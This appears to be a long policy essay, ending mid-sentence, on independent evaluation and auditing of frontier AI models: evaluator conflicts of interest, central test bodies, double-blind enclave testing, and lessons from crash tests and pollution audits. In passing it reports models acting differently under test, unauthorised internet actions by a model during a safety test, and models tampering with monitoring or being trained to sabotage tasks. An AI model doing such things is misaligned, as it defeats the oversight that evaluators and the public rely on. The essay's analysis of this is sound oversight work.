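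The three safety researchers OpenAI fired published a letter answering the allegations, and the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the statement, dated October 9, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

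Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to help outside evaluators can still send them a document that company rules keep confidential. OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets, and the researchers to defend their reputations. But OpenAI investigated a dispute in which it had a stake and then announced the result, so readers face the same difficulty as with a system card. Outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared, and what OpenAI had told the researchers they could share, before deciding who was right.

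Whoever was right, other employees may now be more careful. Suppose 20 people know about a flaw in a company's monitoring, and each has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will speak up. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 2 percent, that chance falls to 33 percent.

OpenAI's list of approved employees limits what Apollo can find out, but the people on it at least know that the company has agreed to let them talk to Apollo. An evaluator would learn more if clear rules gave every employee the same assurance.

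### Loopholes in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's first objection to AEF-1 is that its checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left OpenAI the previous week, or is considering a job offer there, could truthfully answer "no". He compares this with the journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to consider competing interests from the previous 48 months.

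Some outside evaluators have had work ties to the companies they assessed. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher who had worked at OpenAI contributed to a report evaluating the company, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. A third researcher had consulted for OpenAI before co-writing a Transluce report that covered one of OpenAI's models.

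METR's broader policy worked better than the checklist in the first case, because METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in its assessment. OpenAI's November protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The objection is still a good one, because a reassuring checklist answer about a real conflict may mislead people who read nothing else. The Forum could fix this by asking about the past four years and any current job talks.

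AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not explicitly forbid a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

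His example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works inside OpenAI. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Mowshowitz repeats a report that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator in that position might have reasons to please both developers, and it would be hard to tell which influence was stronger. Apollo has a stricter policy of rejecting investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

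The third objection is that AEF-1 doesn't adequately cover ties to family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluator and then assesses her company, with funding from their father's charity. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch this. Apollo's policy of removing anyone with a financial interest might not either, because the man no longer owns the shares. METR's reasonable outsider would surely object, which is a reason to have a general test as well as a list.

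Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for ignoring decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are self-citations. This may explain why the standard lacks protections that are routine at medical journals, though it does not make any clause wrong.

### Shared funders and staff

Bak-Coleman objects more broadly to where evaluators get their money and staff. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities concerned with AI risk. Those charities support evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of METR's board members, for instance, is its former chief operating officer and was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organisation in the field, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity that funds AI safety work. Bak-Coleman asks whether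 we would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar connections to BP and Shell. He adds that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

A donor's stake in a developer could be large enough to affect an evaluator's independence. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. A report that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost the donor $50 million, or five years of grants. The evaluator's managers could work this out themselves and feel pressure without any threat from the donor.

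Many of these donors, however, give money because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they may be happier with an alarming report than a reassuring one. An evaluator that depends on them could have a reason to exaggerate danger, and its staff may also share their beliefs. It is therefore hard to predict whether this conflict would lead an evaluator to overstate or understate the danger, but readers could judge this better if evaluators published their major donors' holdings in AI companies.

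It is harder to prevent staff from moving between developers and evaluators. Few people know how to examine a leading model or a training run, and many of them learned at the companies that build such models. An evaluator that refused to hire former employees of those companies would have fewer conflicts, but it might miss more problems. It could instead bar them from assessing their old company for a few years, while still letting them assess others. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that former employees have sold their shares, or that donors have given theirs to charity. He answers that public trust depends on the structure as well as on individual honesty.

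He has strong views. He considers the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" one, while many of the organisations he criticises exist because their founders take that claim seriously. But anyone can check his reading of AEF-1's clauses against the text. METR's willingness to challenge Anthropic also does not close the loopholes he found.

### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer this year, and AEF-1 can't remove that incentive. METR acknowledged this risk in its assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce will face it soon. Transluce's six-week pilot begins in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating access for the second assessment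 while writing its report on the first.

Developers can influence the results by choosing which evaluators to invite back, even if every evaluator is honest. If a field starts with ten strict evaluators and ten lenient ones, and after each round of assessments developers invite back 90 percent of the lenient evaluators and 60 percent of the strict ones, about seven lenient evaluators and two strict ones will remain after three rounds. Each report will still be sincere, but the public will hear mostly from lenient evaluators.

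Longer contracts would help. If a developer agreed to three assessments in advance, the evaluator could write the first two reports without risking its next visit, though the pressure would return with the third. Publishing the requests that developers refuse, as Transluce plans to do, would also make it more embarrassing to shut out a critic. But a developer could avoid that embarrassment by still inviting the critic and giving it a less important question to study.

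Having several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to hide a problem that all of them could find. It does less to reduce their dependence, because each still needs the same developer's permission. An evaluator could work with rival developers instead, but if it has a reputation for harsh reports, none of them may want to work with it.

Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at the power plants they monitor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors, so a plant's owner can't respond to a bad report by declining to renew their contract. AI developers have adopted on-site inspection, but they still decide who gets in and for how long. As long as they do, better contracts can reduce evaluators' dependence on future access but not eliminate it.

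## Whether a central body could compare models objectively

An embedded evaluator studies one company at a time, on terms negotiated with that company. Readers who want to know which of two models is safer still have to compare reports that used different testing methods. A central evaluation body would compare the models itself. It would give every leading model the same tasks, put the same effort into getting the best performance from each, ask questions that no developer had seen, and publish everything it found.

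Most proposals and programmes contain only part of this plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. The auditors would do the testing, so two rival models might still have different testers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to the full design in July 2026 with its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme. Developers can volunteer their models for tests in a sealed environment, and NIST supplies the same hidden data, measures and scoring for all of them. But the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none would show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. NIST plans to add language tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches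 AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind*.

### How two scores become comparable

In a hypothetical example, two developers report accurate scores on similar programming tasks. A central body then gives both models the same 500 new tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own score | 78% | 70% |
| Developer's method | Four attempts, with web search | One attempt, no web search |
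| Central body: one attempt, no web search | 57% | 69% |
| Central body: four attempts, with web search | 77% | 85% |

A customer who had only the developers' scores would choose model A, which seems 8 points better. Under equal conditions, model B leads by 12 points with one attempt and by 8 with four. With 500 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 2 points in either direction, so a lead of 1 or 2 points would mean little, but a lead of 12 is hard to explain that way.

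A central body could test every model with the same settings more easily than it could put equal effort into getting the best from each one. The same instructions can help one model and hurt another. For example, asking models to work step by step improved most of them but often made Google's PaLM worse. The body could first run every model with one standard setup, then let each developer supply its own setup within a fixed limit, such as 20 hours of an engineer's time and $50 of computing per task. If it published both scores, customers could see how well a model works straight away and how well it might work for a skilled user.

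### What "objective" can mean

A comparison is objective in a useful sense if the models are tested under the same conditions, the tester has no stake in the outcome, and someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result. A tester can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a developer might give its rivals' models the same tools as its own but still want its own to score highest, while a university with nothing to gain might carelessly give one model more attempts than another.

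A test is easiest to repeat when everything about it is public. The Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (April 2025) compared 11 leading models on 16 benchmarks and released the code and results so other researchers could check the work. But developers can train their models on public questions. A central body would therefore have to keep its current questions secret, which makes its results harder to check. It could give a sealed copy to a second institution to rerun a sample of the tests, and it could publish the questions once it stopped using them.

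Some answers need a human judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI asks specialists to grade models' answers about the news, then builds automated judges that imitate them. The specialists' agreement on whether answers were neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When specialists disagree and a larger group can't settle it either, Forum AI takes a majority vote. Another panel might well vote differently, so results like these are less repeatable than scores from a program that checks whether code works.

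Goldfarb and colleagues argue that regulators rarely have the expertise to write good tests. Forum AI offers to supply that expertise, so it would benefit if the argument were accepted. Even so, a central body would need outside specialists for subjects such as medicine and virology.

### Choosing what to measure

Even if a central body measured every model accurately, its ranking could depend on which abilities and dangers it decided mattered most. Suppose model A scores 90 for programming and 60 for refusing dangerous requests, while model B scores 70 and 80. Both average 75 if the two scores count equally. If programming counts double, A leads by 80 to 73. If refusals count double, B leads by 77 to 70.

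The body could avoid some of this problem by publishing separate scores instead of a single ranking, but it would still have to decide what to test. If it did not test for attempts to manipulate users, for example, readers would not learn which model was more manipulative. Developers already make these choices for their own reports, and although a central body would have no product to sell, its choices would also reflect somebody's priorities.

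Countries may reasonably choose to test for different things. When Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a Google model in 2026, it wrote questions about harmful content in Singapore, where officials may worry about different material than officials in Texas. A central body could handle these differences by giving every model a common set of tests and letting countries add their own. It could also hold public consultations on what to include and publish its reasons, so that people could argue about the priorities without having to dispute the measurements.

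### The nearest existing institutions

The US government has much of the access a central body would need. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give it early access, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. CAISI depended on agreements with developers, and Congress had not established it in law.

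The public can see little of this work. In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out an executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

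The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

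The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator, and the institute has relied on developers to give it access. It has still published unwelcome findings about named models, including the unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

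National institutes also test models together. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili for a 2025 exercise on AI agents, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. A global body organised in the same way could include many countries and still leave most of them unable to check its results.

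Private groups publish more, and developers already rely on some of them. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash took the model's result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The questions were "semi-private", meaning ARC Prize doesn't publish them but developers' computers receive them during the test. Google itself calculated its models' scores on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. VentureBeat reported that another company, Prolific, compares models by asking a representative sample of people to judge them without knowing which is which.

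| Institution | What it can test | What it can compel | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (formerly CAISI) | Models from five developers, some unreleased | Nothing under its agreements | No model reports since the 2026 pause |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share, and public ones | Nothing when founded | Selected findings, some about named models |
| NIST's AITE | Models that developers volunteer | Nothing | Its plans and scoring rules, but not the test data |
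| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the European market | Access to models and information | Little, since it receives developers' full safety reports privately |
| Private benchmark groups | Mostly models that anyone can use | Nothing | Scores, and sometimes questions and code |
| Proposed central body | Every leading model | Access, if a law provided for it | All results, and questions after use |

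The EU's AI Office would be the easiest of these to turn into a central body that tests every model, because it already has the legal power to insist on testing. It would need to run many more tests and publish the results.

### Google's double-blind pilot

A central body would soon run out of good questions if developers saw each one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. A tester who questions a model over the internet sends the questions to the developer's computers as ordinary text. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the tester can't confirm that it hasn't. A tester with its own copy of the model could keep the questions private, but developers closely guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and won't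 hand them over.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a possible solution, double-blind evaluation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam begins. Two organisations used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model, and Singapore's institute used its own questions.

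The method relies on a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. Even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. A test has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave on a rented machine. This gives it one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
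3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this matches the software they agreed on.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its private material. It can black out the parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the code that the other has left visible. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
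7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both sides, as they agreed.

The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinates the evaluation. Anthropic and the British institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but only with an old public model and a few public questions, so neither had anything confidential to protect. Encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing needed.

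The pilot did not fully carry out the sixth step. Google would have needed a lot of engineering work to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that would handle its questions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI also had to trust Google because the enclave ran on Google's cloud and Google's services helped confirm the software's fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. A cloud company usually has little reason to do that, but Google had made the model being tested. Another cloud company would be a better host, although the developer would then have to trust it with the model.

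The small Gemini model ran on a single chip, but larger models would need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues also found that the main bottleneck was the work of lawyers and code reviewers, not the computing. A central body could reduce that work by agreeing with all developers on one contract and one set of software.

Encryption can keep the questions secret, but it can't by itself prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. A central body could compare the model's answers with those from the public product, or have the developer publish a fingerprint of the weights and confirm under oath that it sells the same model. The pilot is good evidence that double-blind testing is possible. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, described the test in detail but published no scores, so readers learned nothing about how safe the model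 was.

### What crash tests achieved

The Federation of American Scientists compares AI models with cars, whose buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's own safety assessment. The comparison is good, though American car makers do certify for themselves that their cars meet the legal minimum, and the government checks only some of them. Buyers get independent comparisons from two separate programmes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a government agency, crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own tests. Insurers pay less when fewer people are hurt, so they have a stake in safety but not in any particular car.

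The IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one. Meta could enter a special version of Llama 4 on Arena because it supplied the model itself. A central body could test models through ordinary customer accounts opened under other names, though the developer would still receive its questions.

Crash-test results predict how likely drivers are to survive real crashes. In 1994 the government agency found that, in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, belted drivers of cars that had done well in its tests were about 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than those in cars that had done badly. In later research on crashes into the driver's side, the IIHS found that drivers of cars with its best side rating were about 70 percent less likely to die than those in cars with its worst.

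Those studies can't establish that publishing the ratings saved lives, because manufacturers might have improved their cars anyway. The manufacturers' response to a new test is better evidence. In 2012, the IIHS began driving cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side, and just three of the first 11 cars earned one of its top two ratings. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and later models did much better.

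Some carmakers had improved only what the IIHS measured. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The IIHS soon started rating the passenger's side too. Even the narrow redesigns protected drivers, so the test did some good, but the IIHS had to keep changing it.

AI evaluators would find it much harder than car safety researchers to confirm that their scores predict harm. Thousands of people die in car crashes every year, so researchers can check whether cars with better safety scores protect people better. Nobody can check a bioweapons test in the same way, because there is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. A central body could start with dangers that leave more evidence, such as fraud and hacking, and compare its scores with the incidents that banks and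 security teams report.

### Training to the test, and noticing it

Keeping test questions hidden stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on thousands of similar questions. An official comparison would probably encourage more of this training, because a good result would be worth more to a developer than a good result on one of dozens of leaderboards.

Goldfarb and colleagues keep about 65 percent of their questions from one round to the next and replace the rest. A central body could do the same and compare how much a model improves on the old and new questions, much as Epoch AI could with its hidden FrontierMath problems. A much bigger improvement on the old questions would suggest that they had leaked. If the model improved equally on both, it might be more capable, or the developer might have trained it to handle that type of question. To tell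 which, the body would need tasks in a quite different format.

A product can also behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company's software detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators uncovered the deception after university researchers measured exhaust from the cars as they were driven.

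An AI model might change its behaviour during a test even if nobody programmed it to. Models form views about whether a situation is real, and they can be wrong, as when Claude models explained away signs that they had reached the real internet. A central body's tests might be especially easy to recognise, because every model would face the same format and descriptions of it would end up in training data. The body could vary its tests and disguise them as ordinary work, but it would also need to check how models behave in real use, much as cars are measured on the road. Developers could let it examine a random sample of usage records, with customers' private details removed.

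### Errors, politics and money

A mistake by a central body could affect every model's score. If its test marked every correct answer wrong on 16 percent of the questions, as OpenAI found in a benchmark it later stopped using, a model that could solve 75 percent of the tasks would score 63 percent. One that could solve 50 percent would score 42 percent. Readers would still know which model was better. But if 70 percent were the threshold for extra safeguards, the stronger model would wrongly appear below it. Shared errors are therefore more dangerous when officials use a score to decide whether a model is safe than when customers use it to choose between models.

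A second body with its own questions would make such mistakes easier to find. Car buyers benefit from both a government testing programme and an insurers' one, because each can cover things the other has missed. Developers and universities should also remain free to publish their own tests, which would help the central body notice when its results looked strange.

There is no settled way to do this kind of testing well. After a meeting of the international network in San Diego, UK AISI reported agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems, such as a model together with its tools, and not just the model, but the best way to do this was still unsettled. A government seal might make a poor method look authoritative and discourage people from trying better ones. But waiting for the science to mature would leave developers using the same poor methods, each in a different way. Testing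 twenty models in the same way would also help researchers learn which tests give consistent results.

Governments have their own interests. They want their own companies to win, buy AI for their armed forces, and sometimes have disputes with developers, as the Pentagon has with Anthropic. According to NIST, CAISI has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well be true, but an American agency has reasons to want that result, and a Chinese reader might fairly ask for a test by somebody else.

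The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing. Adan and colleagues say that independent evaluators need to be free to reach and publish their own conclusions, able to run and repeat the tests, and secure enough to continue for years. The American centre stopped publishing and lost two directors in 2026, so it has had trouble with both freedom and security. A law could help by fixing the centre's budget for several years, limiting the grounds for dismissing its director, and requiring it to publish its results by a certain date, whether or not the White House approves of them. Several countries could also fund a body together, so that no single government could stop it from publishing.

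Money is less of an obstacle than the American centre's budget suggests. If thoroughly testing a model cost $1 million and developers released 25 leading models a year, the work would cost $25 million, which is two and a half times the centre's budget but about 0.03 percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and developers can pay them more. However, a central body would use them more efficiently, because one team could write a biology test for every model instead of five companies each writing their own.

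### Testing models before release

A body that tested every leading model before its release would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. It might hold several companies' most valuable secrets, along with copies of models without safeguards, which would help with dangerous biology. Enclaves could reduce this risk by letting the body test models without keeping their weights, but it would still have to protect its questions and some of the models' answers. It also could not safely publish everything. If a model broke into a bank, the body would have to release the score but withhold the details until the bank had fixed the flaw.

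Developers would also worry about delays. If a full set of tests took six weeks, a company that released a new model every two months would spend most of its time waiting. The body could test for the most serious dangers before release and run the remaining tests afterwards. It would know less before release about how a model behaves over long projects, but customers could compare the model with others on the day it came out.

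A central body could begin with models that are already on sale, because it would need no special permission to test them. Filters on the public versions would sometimes hide what the models could do, so the body would learn more about the risk to ordinary users than about the danger from a stolen copy. To test helpful-only copies or unreleased models, it would need either a law requiring developers to cooperate or their voluntary agreement, which those with the most to hide could refuse.

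## Who should choose and pay the auditors

Governments could leave the testing to competing private auditors instead of creating a central body. Competition might produce better methods, and one auditor's mistake would affect fewer models. But an auditor that a developer hires, pays and can replace has a reason to please that developer. Credit rating agencies have worked on similar terms for decades, since bond issuers usually choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

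### What happened to credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies originally sold ratings to investors. Around 1970 they began charging the issuers, the organisations that sell the debt, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An issuer with a high rating can borrow more cheaply, and one that dislikes its rating can try another agency.

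Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky home loans, then had to downgrade them. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the mistake, because banks with their own money at stake misjudged the same loans. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that come closer to isolating the cause. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring securities made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

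Letting issuers choose their rating agency can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly rating a bond too highly, and the mistakes are independent. An issuer that can consult three agencies and use the most generous rating will get an inflated one 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). With six agencies, it rises to 74 percent, so more competition makes the published ratings worse.

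In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded credit rating agencies to charge upfront, which made their income depend less on giving a favourable rating. Issuers could still choose which agency to use.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to change how factories' auditors were chosen and paid. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they chose and paid. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

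These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. When the researchers sent engineers to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants, 59 percent of readings for one air pollutant were above the legal limit, compared with the 7 percent that auditors had reported.

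The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the old system, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
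4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

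Plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain, since it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

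### Why the four changes belong together

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, auditors known for leniency will get more work. If the regulator assigns auditors but pays them too little, they may skip the measurements. If it raises their pay without checking their work, they can take the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

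The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have contributed.

An AI regulator could copy the first three changes fairly directly by assigning auditors, paying them from a fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests on the same version of the model. Paying for accuracy would be harder. A second pollution reading can approximate the true level, but two AI auditors might use the same weak test and agree on the wrong answer. Auditors who earned a bonus for agreeing might also learn to report whatever they expected the other team to say.

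The regulator could instead test auditors on planted faults that it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman. For example, a developer could secretly train one copy of a model to sabotage certain tasks, or remove a few entries from its monitoring records, and the regulator would then see which auditors noticed. This would reward thorough searching, but only for the kinds of fault somebody had thought to plant.

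The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors might eventually have colluded with the engineers who checked them. The reduction in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. A truthful audit of an AI developer might change little if nobody had the power to act on it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence. They would examine the whole company, not just one model, because a company could otherwise pass an audit of its public product while running a more dangerous model internally.

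The plan has four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much they can rely on an audit. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Anything the company hides; dangerous abilities that take skill to elicit |
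| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training records; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Long-running concealment; problems outside the samples |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internal workings; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
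| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

An auditor at the first level mostly relies on what the company says. At the second, it repeats a sample of the company's tests and could catch a developer that had published only its favourable results. The higher levels are meant to rule out deliberate deception, and the fourth is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

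Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought the third level would be very difficult and the fourth infeasible. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of the second level but covered only the pace of the company's research.

The plan's rules on independence get stricter as the level rises. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. From the second level, auditors should also wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and should not depend too heavily on one client. At the third level, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict separation between auditing and consulting, and standard contracts so that developers can't shop around for an auditor that accepts less access.

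They propose an "auditor of auditors" to inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The board can investigate and fine the auditors of public companies, but those companies still hire their auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it.

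The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if developers had to buy more audits. That is a reason to be cautious about their recommendation for more audits. Their doubts about letting developers pay are more persuasive, because many of their organisations could benefit from those fees.

### Licensed verifiers

Several American bills would instead have the government license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2019, which they called "regulatory markets". In their version, the government sets the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. Developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

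Fathom, an organisation that lobbies for the idea, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Its main effort has been California's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early draft offered developers who took part immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. That would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit.

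The bill stalled in 2025 and returned in a different form. According to BSA, a trade group for software companies, legislators removed a proposed state commission and the instruction to develop safety standards in August 2026, and clarified that developers do not have to use a verifier. BSA still thought it was too early for California to create its own system. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that the governor signed the bill on September 9, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

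Both laws will take time to have any effect. California is to certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The registry must open by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both bills. In November the governor published a roadmap for implementing the state's new AI laws, and Fathom (2026) welcomed it as reflecting many of its recommendations.

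The audits covered by California's laws examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without asking whether the framework was any good.

Other legislatures have gone in different directions:

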